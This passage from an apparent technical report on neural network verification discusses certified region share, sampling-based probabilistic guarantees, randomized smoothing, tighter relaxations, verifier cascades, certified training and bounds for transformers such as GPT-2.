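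Whether two verifiers complement each other also depends on the time limit. On one ACAS Xu query, nnenum took 1.0 second and PyRAT took 2.1. On another, nnenum took 3.6 seconds and PyRAT took 1.4. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, each tool would certify a query that the other misses. With the competition's limit of 116 seconds, each proved all 139 safe queries.

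## Measuring how much of an input region is certified

A verifier can often certify a property on most of an input region even when the property fails somewhere in the region or the verifier cannot prove it for the whole region. The certified region share measures this partial result, which query coverage does not count.

### Splitting the region and adding up the pieces

Ordinary branch and bound stops at the first violation. To measure a share, the verifier continues and separately totals the volume of the boxes on which it has proved the property and the volume of the boxes on which its bounds show that every input violates it. The verifier keeps splitting all other boxes.

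Whenever the procedure stops,

safe total ÷ volume of X ≤ safe share ≤ 1 − (violating total ÷ volume of X).

The left-hand side is the certified region share. The earlier two-input network with a limit of 5 is safe on 98.3% of its square. Cutting that square into equal smaller squares and computing intervals on each gives these results:

| Squares | Proved safe | Proved violating | Safe share lies between |
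|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 75% and 100% |
| 16 | 14 | 0 | 87.5% and 100% |
| 64 | 60 | 0 | 93.8% and 100% |
| 256 | 247 | 1 | 96.5% and 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 997 | 11 | 97.4% and 98.9% |

A verifier that splits only the unresolved squares reaches the last row after bounding 65 squares. The unresolved squares lie along the border between safe and violating inputs. Halving their sides doubles the number needed to cover that border but quarters the area of each, so the unresolved area halves with each row. With five inputs, the border has four dimensions, so each halving multiplies the number of boxes by about 16.

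Boetius and colleagues apply this procedure to any input distribution that lets one calculate the probability of a box. Their algorithm uses CROWN to bound the network's output on the most probable open boxes first, and splits boxes along the input dimensions. They prove that both bounds on the share hold throughout the run, and that they converge to the true share if the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the limit. The proof does not cover rounding errors. The same bounds can be used to prove statements about ratios, such as that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as others.

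They tested the algorithm on ACAS Xu networks that violate the benchmark's second property, using a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The table gives their bounds on the violating share for three networks and the exact values a slower program had computed.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
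| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

For N₄,₃, one minute is enough to prove that at least 97.7% of the region is safe. An ordinary verifier would report only "violated" for all three networks.

The method does not extend easily to images. Verifiers for image networks split on neurons, and the resulting pieces are not boxes, so their volumes take a lot of computation. The method can be too slow even with few inputs. On networks that predict income from census data, Boetius and colleagues checked a fairness property with seven input variables in under 30 minutes, but with eight they exceeded their one-hour limit.

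### Why an exact count is hard

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the exact version of this task. It treats the inputs as a finite grid, as they are on any computer, and counts the grid points that violate the property. The algorithm calls a complete verifier twice on each piece of the input region, once to look for a violation and once to look for a safe input, and splits the piece if it finds both. In the paper's worked example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%) violate the property.

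They prove that the problem is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions of an NP problem, such as counting the true-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero. The proof uses Katz and colleagues' encoding of formulas as networks. In the repaired form of that encoding, only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 can violate the property, so each satisfying assignment corresponds to one violating input.

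Volume is no easier to compute. Passing each input through a steep ramp at ½, built from two ReLUs, turns nearly every value between 0 and 1 into exactly 0 or 1. Each assignment of n variables then occupies about 2⁻ⁿ of the input cube, so if the ramps are steep enough, multiplying the violating volume by 2ⁿ and rounding gives the number of satisfying assignments.

Approximating the count to within a fixed factor is also hard. Such an approximation would be zero exactly when the true count is zero, so it would decide whether the query is safe. But random sampling can easily estimate the violating share to within a fixed margin of error. About 26,500 random inputs give an estimate within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of the network's input dimension. However, sampling cannot reliably distinguish a tiny violating share from zero.

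### Agarwal's measurement on nested boxes

Agarwal measured a certified share on a network with two inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output, trained to satisfy f(x) ≥ 0.5 on the square where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal computed interval bounds on ten nested boxes covering from 4% to 100% of the square. The bounds certified the boxes covering up to 49% of the square and were inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. On the full square, the lower bound was 0.0002. Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the paper's trilemma.

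The property may be false on the full square. The network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, and some of the errors may lie inside the square, in which case no sound verifier could certify all of it. This could be checked quickly. The 32 neurons divide the plane along at most 32 lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so solving at most 529 small linear programs would give its exact minimum over the square.

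Testing nested boxes also measures the largest certified box among those tried, which can be much smaller than the total area that intervals can certify. For the earlier two-input network, the interval bound is 8s on a square that reaches from −s to s in both inputs. With a limit of 5, the largest certified square has s = 0.625 and covers 39% of the region. Intervals on 1,024 small squares certified 97.4% of the same region. Agarwal's 49% is therefore a lower bound on what intervals could certify with splitting.

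The paper calls the 49% "coverage" and the rest a "miss rate". Both figures describe one network, so they do not measure the share of safe networks that intervals certify.

### What a clean run of random tests proves

Sampling is an attractive option when bounds are impractical to compute. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for YOLO, a widely used network that locates objects in photographs. Running the network on random inputs needs far less memory.

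Suppose n inputs, drawn independently from the region, all satisfy the property. If the violating share were p or more, the probability of such a clean run would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. One can therefore state, with confidence 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, that the violating share is below p. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, the required number of draws is ln(0.001) ÷ ln(0.995), rounded up to 1,379. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs. "Confidence" refers to the sampling procedure. If the violating share is 0.5% or more, at most one run in a thousand will find no violations.

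Sampling the part of a region that a verifier leaves uncertified can bound the violating share of the whole region. If a sound verifier certifies 90% of a region and 1,379 random draws from the remaining 10% contain no violations, then with 99.9% confidence the violating share of the whole region is below 0.05%.

### ε-ProVe: boxes that are almost entirely safe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) combines this calculation with splitting. Its method, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 random inputs from a box. It labels the box safe if all of them are safe, and unsafe if all of them violate the property. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats, stopping once the boxes reach a minimum size.

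The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the volume of each box it labels safe violates the property. This holds for all these boxes at once, so the method draws more than the 1,379 inputs per box that would be enough for a single box. Marzari and colleagues calculate that 3,250 draws per box are enough for up to 10,000 returned boxes. Strictly, the count should include every box the method tests, even those it later splits, because each test could produce an error. In that case, 3,500 draws per box are enough for about 41,000 tests.

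A second guarantee puts a lower bound on the share of the safe volume that ε-ProVe finds. If the safe set can be cut into boxes whose sides are at least k times the minimum length, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of that volume, where d is the number of inputs. With k = 10, this bound is 64% for two inputs, 33% for five and less than 1% for 22.

The measured results are much better than that. On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe returned 335 boxes covering 78.5% of the region in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, the boxes covered 64.7%, compared with an estimate of 67.6% from a million random samples. Across all tests, the safe share ε-ProVe found was on average 1.3% below the reference value.

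The returned boxes can still contain violations. For another two-input network, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes labelled safe and found violations in two of them, covering 0.03% and 0.05% of their volumes. Both are well within the permitted 0.5%, but a sound verifier would have certified neither box. A user who needs proof can run a sound verifier on each returned box and add up only the volumes it certifies.

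Where branch and bound on the inputs is feasible, it can be faster than a probabilistic method, and its bounds are certain. For the ACAS Xu network N₄,₃, ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to bound the violating share by 3.61% with 99.9% confidence. The branch-and-bound algorithm of Boetius and colleagues proved a bound of 2.92% in 10 seconds. It gave a tighter bound in less time than ε-ProVe in 13 of 36 such comparisons.

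### PROVERO: testing against a threshold

*Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2021) describes PROVERO, a tool that tests whether the share of inputs violating a property is below a threshold. Unlike a rule that requires every sampled input to pass, this test can still be useful after a violation is found. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. If the true share is at most θ, PROVERO answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ, and if the share is above θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. Between the two values, either answer is allowed.

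A test with a fixed number of draws could compare the observed share with the midpoint, θ + η/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, shows that 2·ln(1/δ)/η² draws are enough. For a margin η of one percentage point and δ = 1%, that is about 92,000 draws. PROVERO adapts the number of draws and can stop early when the share is far from the threshold. It needs only the network's outputs, and it gave answers for large networks on which existing verifiers were inconclusive. If θ is above zero, a "yes" does not rule out violations.

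### PT-LiRPA: sampled ranges inside a verifier

Linear bounds depend on the range of each hidden neuron, and sound ranges are often too wide. PT-LiRPA, introduced in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), instead estimates each range by running the network on random inputs from the region and recording the neuron's lowest and highest values. It then uses these narrower ranges to compute linear bounds with CROWN or a related method. The output bounds are tighter but no longer certain, because some inputs may push a neuron outside its sampled range.

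The paper proves two guarantees. The weaker one states that, with a chosen confidence, the output bound holds on at least a fraction R of the region. For a network with m neurons and a confidence of ψ, each neuron needs

ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) ÷ ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

draws. The experiments use 350,000. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, this supports R of about 99.1% at 99% confidence. For a network with 45,000 neurons, which the paper also tests, the formula requires about 69 million draws per neuron for R = 99%, and 350,000 draws give no guarantee at all.

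The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. PT-LiRPA widens each sampled range by a correction calculated from the sample's most extreme values, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of minimums and maximums. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − 2mp, where p is the error allowed at each end of each range. This requires the strong assumption that values near the minimum follow a particular family of distributions. If a neuron's value dips sharply in a spot that no draw reached, the correction doesn't account for the dip, because it is calculated only from the sample. There is also no formula for the number of draws needed.

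With 350,000 draws and a stated confidence of 99%, the method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's. Marzari and colleagues also added it to α,β-CROWN on benchmarks from earlier competitions:

| Benchmark | Queries | Left open by α,β-CROWN | Left open with PT-LiRPA | Total time without | Total time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| CIFAR-10, lighting changes | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
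| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA classified all eight open queries as safe. They may well be safe, but none has been proved so, and they therefore do not belong in the numerator of query coverage.

One of the paper's experiments also casts doubt on the stated confidence. On an MNIST network with at least 1,024 hidden neurons, the method's bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once p fell below 0.005. If p has the same meaning there as in the theorem, an overall confidence of 99% requires p to be below 0.000005, far into the range where the method's bounds were looser.

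### Sampling images and verifying around each one

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm and colleagues (2025) sample whole images from the data distribution and run a local robustness check around each one. Their guarantee covers the network's robustness on all but a small share of new inputs from the same distribution.

As a simplified example, suppose a sound verifier certifies local robustness around all of 459 randomly drawn images. The formula for clean runs then gives 99% confidence that the network is robust around more than 99% of images from that source. Each proof covers every perturbation within the radius, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of images. Replacing the verifier with an attack would lose this advantage, because an attack doesn't cover every perturbation.

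Liu and colleagues list the method among those impractical for YOLO because they depend on the number of input dimensions, but Blohm and colleagues state that their sample size does not depend on that number. The local checks may still make the method impractical, since a sound verifier has to handle the full network at every sampled image.

For YOLO, Liu and colleagues estimate the range of the network's outputs from samples and then verify the final step, which selects the boxes drawn around objects. Their formula requires about 1,980 samples for the range to contain the outputs for all but 1% of perturbed inputs with 99% confidence.

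### Rare and adversarial inputs

The formula gives zero confidence that the violating share is exactly zero, even if none of the draws, however many, is a violation. If violations fill one billionth of a region, 3,500 random draws have about a 1 in 290,000 chance of hitting one.

In high dimensions, even an easily found violation can occupy a tiny volume. Suppose that around an MNIST image the correct class leads by

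200ε + (±(x₁ − a₁) ± … ± (x₇₈₄ − a₇₈₄)),

where the signs are fixed and each pixel xᵢ may differ from its original value aᵢ by up to ε. An attacker who moves every pixel in the harmful direction lowers the lead by 784ε, so the network is far from robust. Random changes mostly cancel each other out. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one random draw in 10¹¹ lowers the lead by 200ε. A million random tests would almost certainly all pass, while an attack that follows the gradient would succeed in one step.

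The statistical statement is still correct in this example, because the violating share is minute. It is useful when errors come from a source such as sensor noise with a known distribution. It gives no protection against someone who chooses inputs after studying the network, or against a system whose own actions steer it towards unusual inputs. Bounds that hold with certainty have the same limitation whenever the upper bound on violations is above zero, although a sound verifier also identifies boxes that contain no violation.

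### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random samples and still gives a guarantee against the worst perturbation, but for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier g from a network f. To classify x, g adds normally distributed noise to x and returns the class that f would choose most often. If that class has a probability of at least p, with p above ½, then g gives the same answer for every input within a Euclidean distance of

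σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice one estimates p by running f on many noisy copies of x, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence.

The result holds for g because averaging over noise makes g change gradually, however abruptly f changes, so it does not carry over to f. Suppose f takes a single number as input and is correct everywhere except on an interval of width 0.001 right next to x. With σ = 0.25, the noise lands in that interval with probability at most 0.16%, so the certified radius of g is about 0.74, even though f misclassifies inputs within 0.001 of x.

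Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that their method leaves the network unchanged. Anyone who relies on a smoothing certificate must deploy the smoothed network g, which runs the original network many times for each prediction. Comparisons of certified radii can obscure this difference. Marzari and colleagues report larger radii for PT-LiRPA than for smoothing on six of seven networks, but the PT-LiRPA radii apply to the original networks, while the smoothing radii apply to smoothed versions of them.

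## Raising coverage: tighter bounds and networks trained to be certified

A user can get more certificates by improving the verifier or by using certified training to produce new networks that are easier to certify. A better verifier proves more of the same queries, so the number of safe queries stays fixed and each additional proof raises coverage. Certified training changes the number of safe queries as well as the number of certificates, so coverage can rise even if fewer queries are safe.

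### Slopes, splits and cuts

α,β-CROWN tightens CROWN's linear bounds by tuning slopes (α-CROWN) and the multipliers for split neurons (β-CROWN). In the earlier population of networks that compute 2a·h₁ − a·h₂, with a uniform on [0, 1], coverage was 25% with CROWN's default slopes, 50% with the best slopes and 100% after one split.

The tool also uses cutting planes from two further methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, as its developers explain in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes some of the points a relaxation allows without removing any counterexample. The earlier two-input network, with z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y₁ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂), is a simple case. Its triangle relaxation gives y₁ ≤ 7 on the square, although the true maximum is 6. The sum z₁ + z₂ always equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁,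 so it never exceeds 2. But the relaxation allows z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2 at the corner where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. With the cut z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2,

z₁ + 3z₂ = (z₁ + z₂) + 2z₂ ≤ 2 + 4 = 6,

which is exact.

GCP-CROWN handles cuts much as β-CROWN handles splits. It adds γ(2 − z₁ − z₂) to the upper bound. The bound stays valid for every γ ≥ 0, so GCP-CROWN can tune γ by gradient steps within that range. In this example, γ = 1 gives the tightest bound.

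BICCOS derives cuts from branches that the verifier has already proved. Suppose the verifier has proved the branch where neurons 3 and 5 are on and neuron 8 is off, and then finds that the proof works without fixing neuron 5. Then no counterexample can have neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off. If δᵢ is 1 when neuron i is on and 0 when it is off, the verifier can add the constraint δ₃ ≤ δ₈ to every other branch, including those where neuron 5 is off.

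The competition tests whole tools, so its results don't show how much cuts contribute. In the earlier comparison, α,β-CROWN completely resolved seven benchmarks. On those seven, SuperSimple's single pass with optimised slopes proved 456 of the 1,091 safe queries. Splitting, cuts and a graphics processor together account for most of the other 635.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations can find links between neurons by reasoning about products. They start from an exact description of the ReLU:

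h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h(h − s) = 0.

The last equation forces h to equal 0 or s. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, such as [h₁h₂] for h₁ times h₂, and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite. As a result, the expression that stands for the square of any weighted sum of neurons is at least the square of that sum's value.

In the running example with s₁ = x, s₂ = 2x and f = 2h₁ − h₂, the ReLU equations become [h₁²] = [xh₁] and [h₂²] = 2[xh₂]. The verifier can also multiply constraints that belong to different neurons:

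h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ − 2x ≥ 0 give [h₁h₂] ≥ 2[xh₁] = 2[h₁²]
h₂ ≥ 0 and h₁ − x ≥ 0 give [h₁h₂] ≥ [xh₂] = ½[h₂²]

Therefore

[f²] = 4[h₁²] − 4[h₁h₂] + [h₂²] ≤ 2[h₁h₂] − 4[h₁h₂] + 2[h₁h₂] = 0.

Since f² cannot exceed [f²], f must be 0. The relaxation is exact here without any splitting. If the two multiplied constraints were removed, its bound would be 1, the same as the triangle relaxation's.

The number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons, and earlier semidefinite verifiers also solved a separate program for each wrong class. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, use one program for all classes. If c is the correct class, the program minimises

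y_c − (β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + …),

with one β for each wrong class. In the exact problem one β is 1 and the others are 0, so the minimum automatically selects the most dangerous wrong class. The relaxation also allows fractions. To shrink the program further, they remove most neurons that are always on or always off.

The table compares this with two older methods that solve one program per class. "Products" means the method multiplies constraints as in the example. Certified counts are out of the images the network classifies correctly, and times are averages per image unless marked otherwise.

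| Network | One program, products | Per class, some products | Per class, no products |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 92,776 s for one image | 72,136 s for one image |

The single program is most useful when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has 100, so the older methods solve up to 99 programs per image. With ten classes, the results are mixed. On the wider MNIST network, the single program certified 15 more images than the fastest older method but took more than five times as long. On the narrower MNIST network, it was slower and certified 16 fewer. Boyer and colleagues found that the method loses some certificates on this network when it removes neurons that are always on, because it must then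 loosen some of the remaining constraints.

The CIFAR-100 result implies a query coverage of at least 87%, but the network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly, so about 12% of the 1,000 have a certificate. Even the shortest average time in the table is over nine minutes per image. *Cascading Robustness Verification* describes SDP-CROWN, which is meant to avoid these long running times by adding constraints from semidefinite relaxations to linear bound propagation.

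### Cascades of verifiers

A cascade runs verifiers from fastest to slowest and stops at the first proof, so the slower ones run only on queries that the faster ones fail to prove.

Suppose verifiers V₁ to V_t are all sound, and let Sᵢ be the set of queries that Vᵢ certifies. Every query in each Sᵢ is safe, so every query in their union is safe, and the cascade is sound. The union contains each Sᵢ, so it is at least as large as the largest of them. Dividing by the number of safe queries gives

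coverage of the cascade ≥ the highest coverage of any verifier in it.

The first half of the proof requires every verifier to be sound, because if one of them certifies an unsafe query, the cascade does too.

For N queries and two verifiers that take T₁ and T₂ seconds per query on average, the total time is

N·T₁ + (N − |S₁|)·T₂.

If T₂ is the same for easy and hard queries, the cascade is faster than V₂ alone whenever T₁ < (|S₁|/N) × T₂. For example, a method that takes one second per query, placed before a semidefinite verifier that takes 5,000 seconds, would save time if it certified more than one query in 5,000.

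*Cascading Robustness Verification* gives an MNIST example in which a linear-programming verifier certified 14% of the images, a semidefinite one 22%, and the cascade 36%. At most 48% of the images could be robust, so the semidefinite verifier certified at least 46% of the robust images and the cascade at least 75%. The cascade took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite verifier alone.

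The 14% and 22% add up to exactly 36%, so the two verifiers certified no image in common. This is surprising, because a tighter relaxation would normally certify the easy images as well. The paper's explanation is that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. The running times support this. If all images had taken equally long, skipping 14% of them would have saved only 22 minutes, but the cascade saved 84. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding solver failures, and it would shrink with a more reliable solver.

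A cascade can also combine partial proofs. For one image of an 8, a loose semidefinite relaxation proved that 8 outscores every other digit except 2, where its bound was 0.036 too high. A tighter relaxation proved that last comparison, so the other eight did not need repeating. Combining proofs class by class can certify a query that no single verifier can certify, as long as each comparison is proved by at least one of them.

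### Training on bounds

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class too low a score. With two classes, the usual loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Certified training needs the loss for the worst input in the box around each training image. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, but two approximations enclose it. An attack finds one bad input, and the loss there is at most the worst-case loss. Interval bounds give a lower limit on m over the whole box, and the loss at that limit is at least the worst-case loss.

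IBP training minimises the interval loss, so each step changes the weights to narrow the intervals or increase the correct class's lead. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that intervals, the loosest bounds, have worked better for training than tighter ones. This is because interval bounds change smoothly as the weights change, while tighter bounds may not. CROWN, for example, switches a neuron's lower slope between 0 and 1 when its range crosses a threshold, so a tiny weight change can make the bound jump.

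A network trained this way is easy to certify but often less accurate, because narrow intervals require strong restrictions on the weights. MTL-IBP, the method behind the six networks in the 60,000-query trial, relaxes this pressure by mixing the two losses:

(1 − α) × loss at the attacked input + α × loss from interval bounds.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP training. (This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) For example, suppose an attack reduces the lead to 2, while the interval bound guarantees only that it is at least −3. The adversarial loss is then 0.127 and the interval loss is 3.049. With α = 0.1 the mixed loss is 0.419, and almost three quarters of it comes from the interval term. Even a small α therefore pushes training considerably toward improving the bounds.

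A similar method, CC-IBP, mixes the leads before computing the loss. Here the mixed lead is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5, which gives a loss of 0.201. SABR makes a similar compromise by computing intervals over a small box around the attacked input.

The best training method depends on the verifier. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison at radius 2/255, linear bounds certified more images on the network trained with IBP than on the one trained with MTL-IBP. Branch and bound reverses this order, certifying an average of 63.2% of images on De Palma's MTL-IBP networks. On the IBP network, an attack failed on only 57.5% of images, and no sound verifier can certify more than that.

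### Distillation from robust teachers, and the cost in accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually more accurate than certifiable ones. De Palma uses distillation, which transfers what one network has learned to another, to train a certifiable "student" from an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. The student's training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for the distance between the neuron values in its last hidden layer on the perturbed image and those in the teacher's last hidden layer on the original image. Attacks and interval bounds again approximate the largest such distance over the box.

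The table gives averages over six training runs. The verifier was a branch-and-bound tool that ran for up to 600 seconds per image. "Attack" is the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The last column is certified accuracy divided by this percentage. ImageNet64 is a reduced-size version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Attack | Certified accuracy | Coverage at least |
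|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.8 | 69.0 | 63.5 | 92.0% |
| | With teacher | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.1 | 36.1 | 34.9 | 96.8% |
| | With teacher | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 96.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.3 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 88.2% |
| | With teacher | 43.9 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 85.5% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.4 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 81.0% |
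| | With teacher | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 | 76.9% |

Distillation raised all three average accuracies in every setting, though the gains in attack and certified accuracy at 8/255 are within the variation between runs. The lower bound on coverage fell each time because the number of images that withstood the attack grew proportionally more than the number certified. The distilled networks are still the better choice for a user because they are more accurate and have at least as many certificates, although a user comparing coverage alone would choose the undistilled ones.

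Comparing one student from each setting with its teacher shows how much accuracy certifiability still costs. In each cell, the teacher's percentage comes first.

| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy | Attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 → 81.6 | 73.3 → 70.7 | 1.2 → 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 → 55.1 | 41.6 → 36.8 | 0.0 → 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 → 43.8 | 34.2 → 32.3 | 17.4 → 32.6 |
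| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.3 → 28.2 | 25.3 → 17.9 | 0.0 → 5.6 |

The drop in standard accuracy depends heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, the student loses about 7 points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255. The last column covers fewer images than the others, so one of its values can exceed the attack figure beside it.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at the larger radius, where 1-Lipschitz networks do better. These networks are built so that no score can change by more than the input does. If every pixel moves by at most ε, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε, so a lead of more than 2ε over every other score proves the prediction robust without a verifier.

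### Higher coverage without a safer network

Certified training can raise coverage without changing a network's outputs. In the population 2a·h₁ − a·h₂, training that reduces the interval bound of 2a shrinks a until 2a ≤ 0.5. If every network is trained this way, the coverage of intervals rises from 25% to 100%, although all the networks still output zero everywhere.

Training can also make a network certifiable by one verifier but not another. Training with the triangle's bound, which is a, could stop at a = 0.5. Triangle programs would then certify the network, but intervals would still give a bound of 1 and fail. *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports the same kind of mismatch on real networks.

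The teacher and student at 2/255 are a less extreme case, since the two networks compute different functions. Certified accuracy rose from 1.2% for the teacher to 64.4% for the student, while the share of images that withstood the attack fell slightly. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be from about 1% to 73%, and the student's is between roughly 64% and 71%. The student may therefore be less robust than its teacher, but a user knows which images it is robust on.

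When certified accuracy rises after a change in training, the new network may be safer or only easier to certify. Running a strong attack and a tighter verifier on both the old and new networks helps show which is the case.

### Larger networks and transformers

Graphics processors can now compute bounds for very large image networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates a system called Scepter on networks as large as ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. But a bound that is quick to compute may still be too loose to certify anything.

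Language models are mostly transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers then compute a score aⱼ for each token j, convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and output a weighted average of values vⱼ:

weight of token j = e^(aⱼ) ÷ (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + …).

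This conversion is called softmax. The scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, and interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval multiplication gives x·x a range of −1 to 1, although x·x is never negative.

Treating the weights as independent loses more precision. Suppose a verifier has bounded three weights to [0.45, 0.7], [0.25, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4], and must prove that the first is the largest. The intervals alone allow the second to exceed the first by 0.05. But the weights add up to 1. Since the first is at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.35, which is at least 0.1 less than the first.

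*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that when each score has its own interval, the attention average reaches its exact maximum and minimum at corners of the box of scores, where every score is at one end of its interval. Raising a token's score raises the average if its value vⱼ is above the current average and lowers it otherwise. At the maximum, tokens with high values therefore have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting n tokens by value, a verifier needs to try only about n corners instead of 2ⁿ.

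Most earlier work on language concerned text classifiers and replaced words. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes classifiers trained with interval bounds to withstand word substitutions, and DeepT, which verifies transformers against synonyms. DeepT uses zonotopes, sets of the form

centre + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …,

where the vectors g are fixed and each weight w varies between −1 and 1. Neurons that share a weight stay linked, which intervals cannot represent.

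#### Certificates for GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends zonotopes to polynomials in the weights, so that the products in attention scores stay exact. The method tests whether the token with the largest attention weight stays the same under every permitted perturbation. At all six perturbation radii, it certified as many queries in the first layer of a small transformer as an attack had failed to break. CROWN's certified share was about 28 percentage points lower on average.

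They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in its first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, that seem to detect repeated names. The method was tested on 60 sentences with a repeated name, using a radius of 0.0005. It certified that head 0.10's main target stays fixed for all 60 sentences, but did so for head 0.1 on only one. The proofs cover only where a single head attends, so they don't guarantee what text the model produces.

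To certify the whole model's next-token prediction, the method replaces the stack of layers with a linear approximation and adds a term for the error. A provable limit on that error exists, but the experiments use a smaller one, estimated from random samples and doubled for GPT-2 as a safety margin. The certificates therefore do not meet this report's definition of soundness. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which supports the estimate but does not prove it. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

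The input sets are also tiny. Each is a box in which every number in every embedding may change by up to ε, and according to the paper, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest change of token. A box this small contains no other sentence, so a certificate for it covers small numerical disturbances inside the model but not a change to even one word. A larger box still would not cover inserting or deleting a word, because that changes the number of embeddings.

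Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, represent real rewordings of a sentence by taking, for each word, the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of its synonyms. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five versions, the combined set covers almost ten million sentences. They report that verifiers cannot yet carry such a set through the full model, so they analyse one layer at a time, building each layer's input set from the values that sampled rewordings produce there. That set may miss values that other rewordings would produce.

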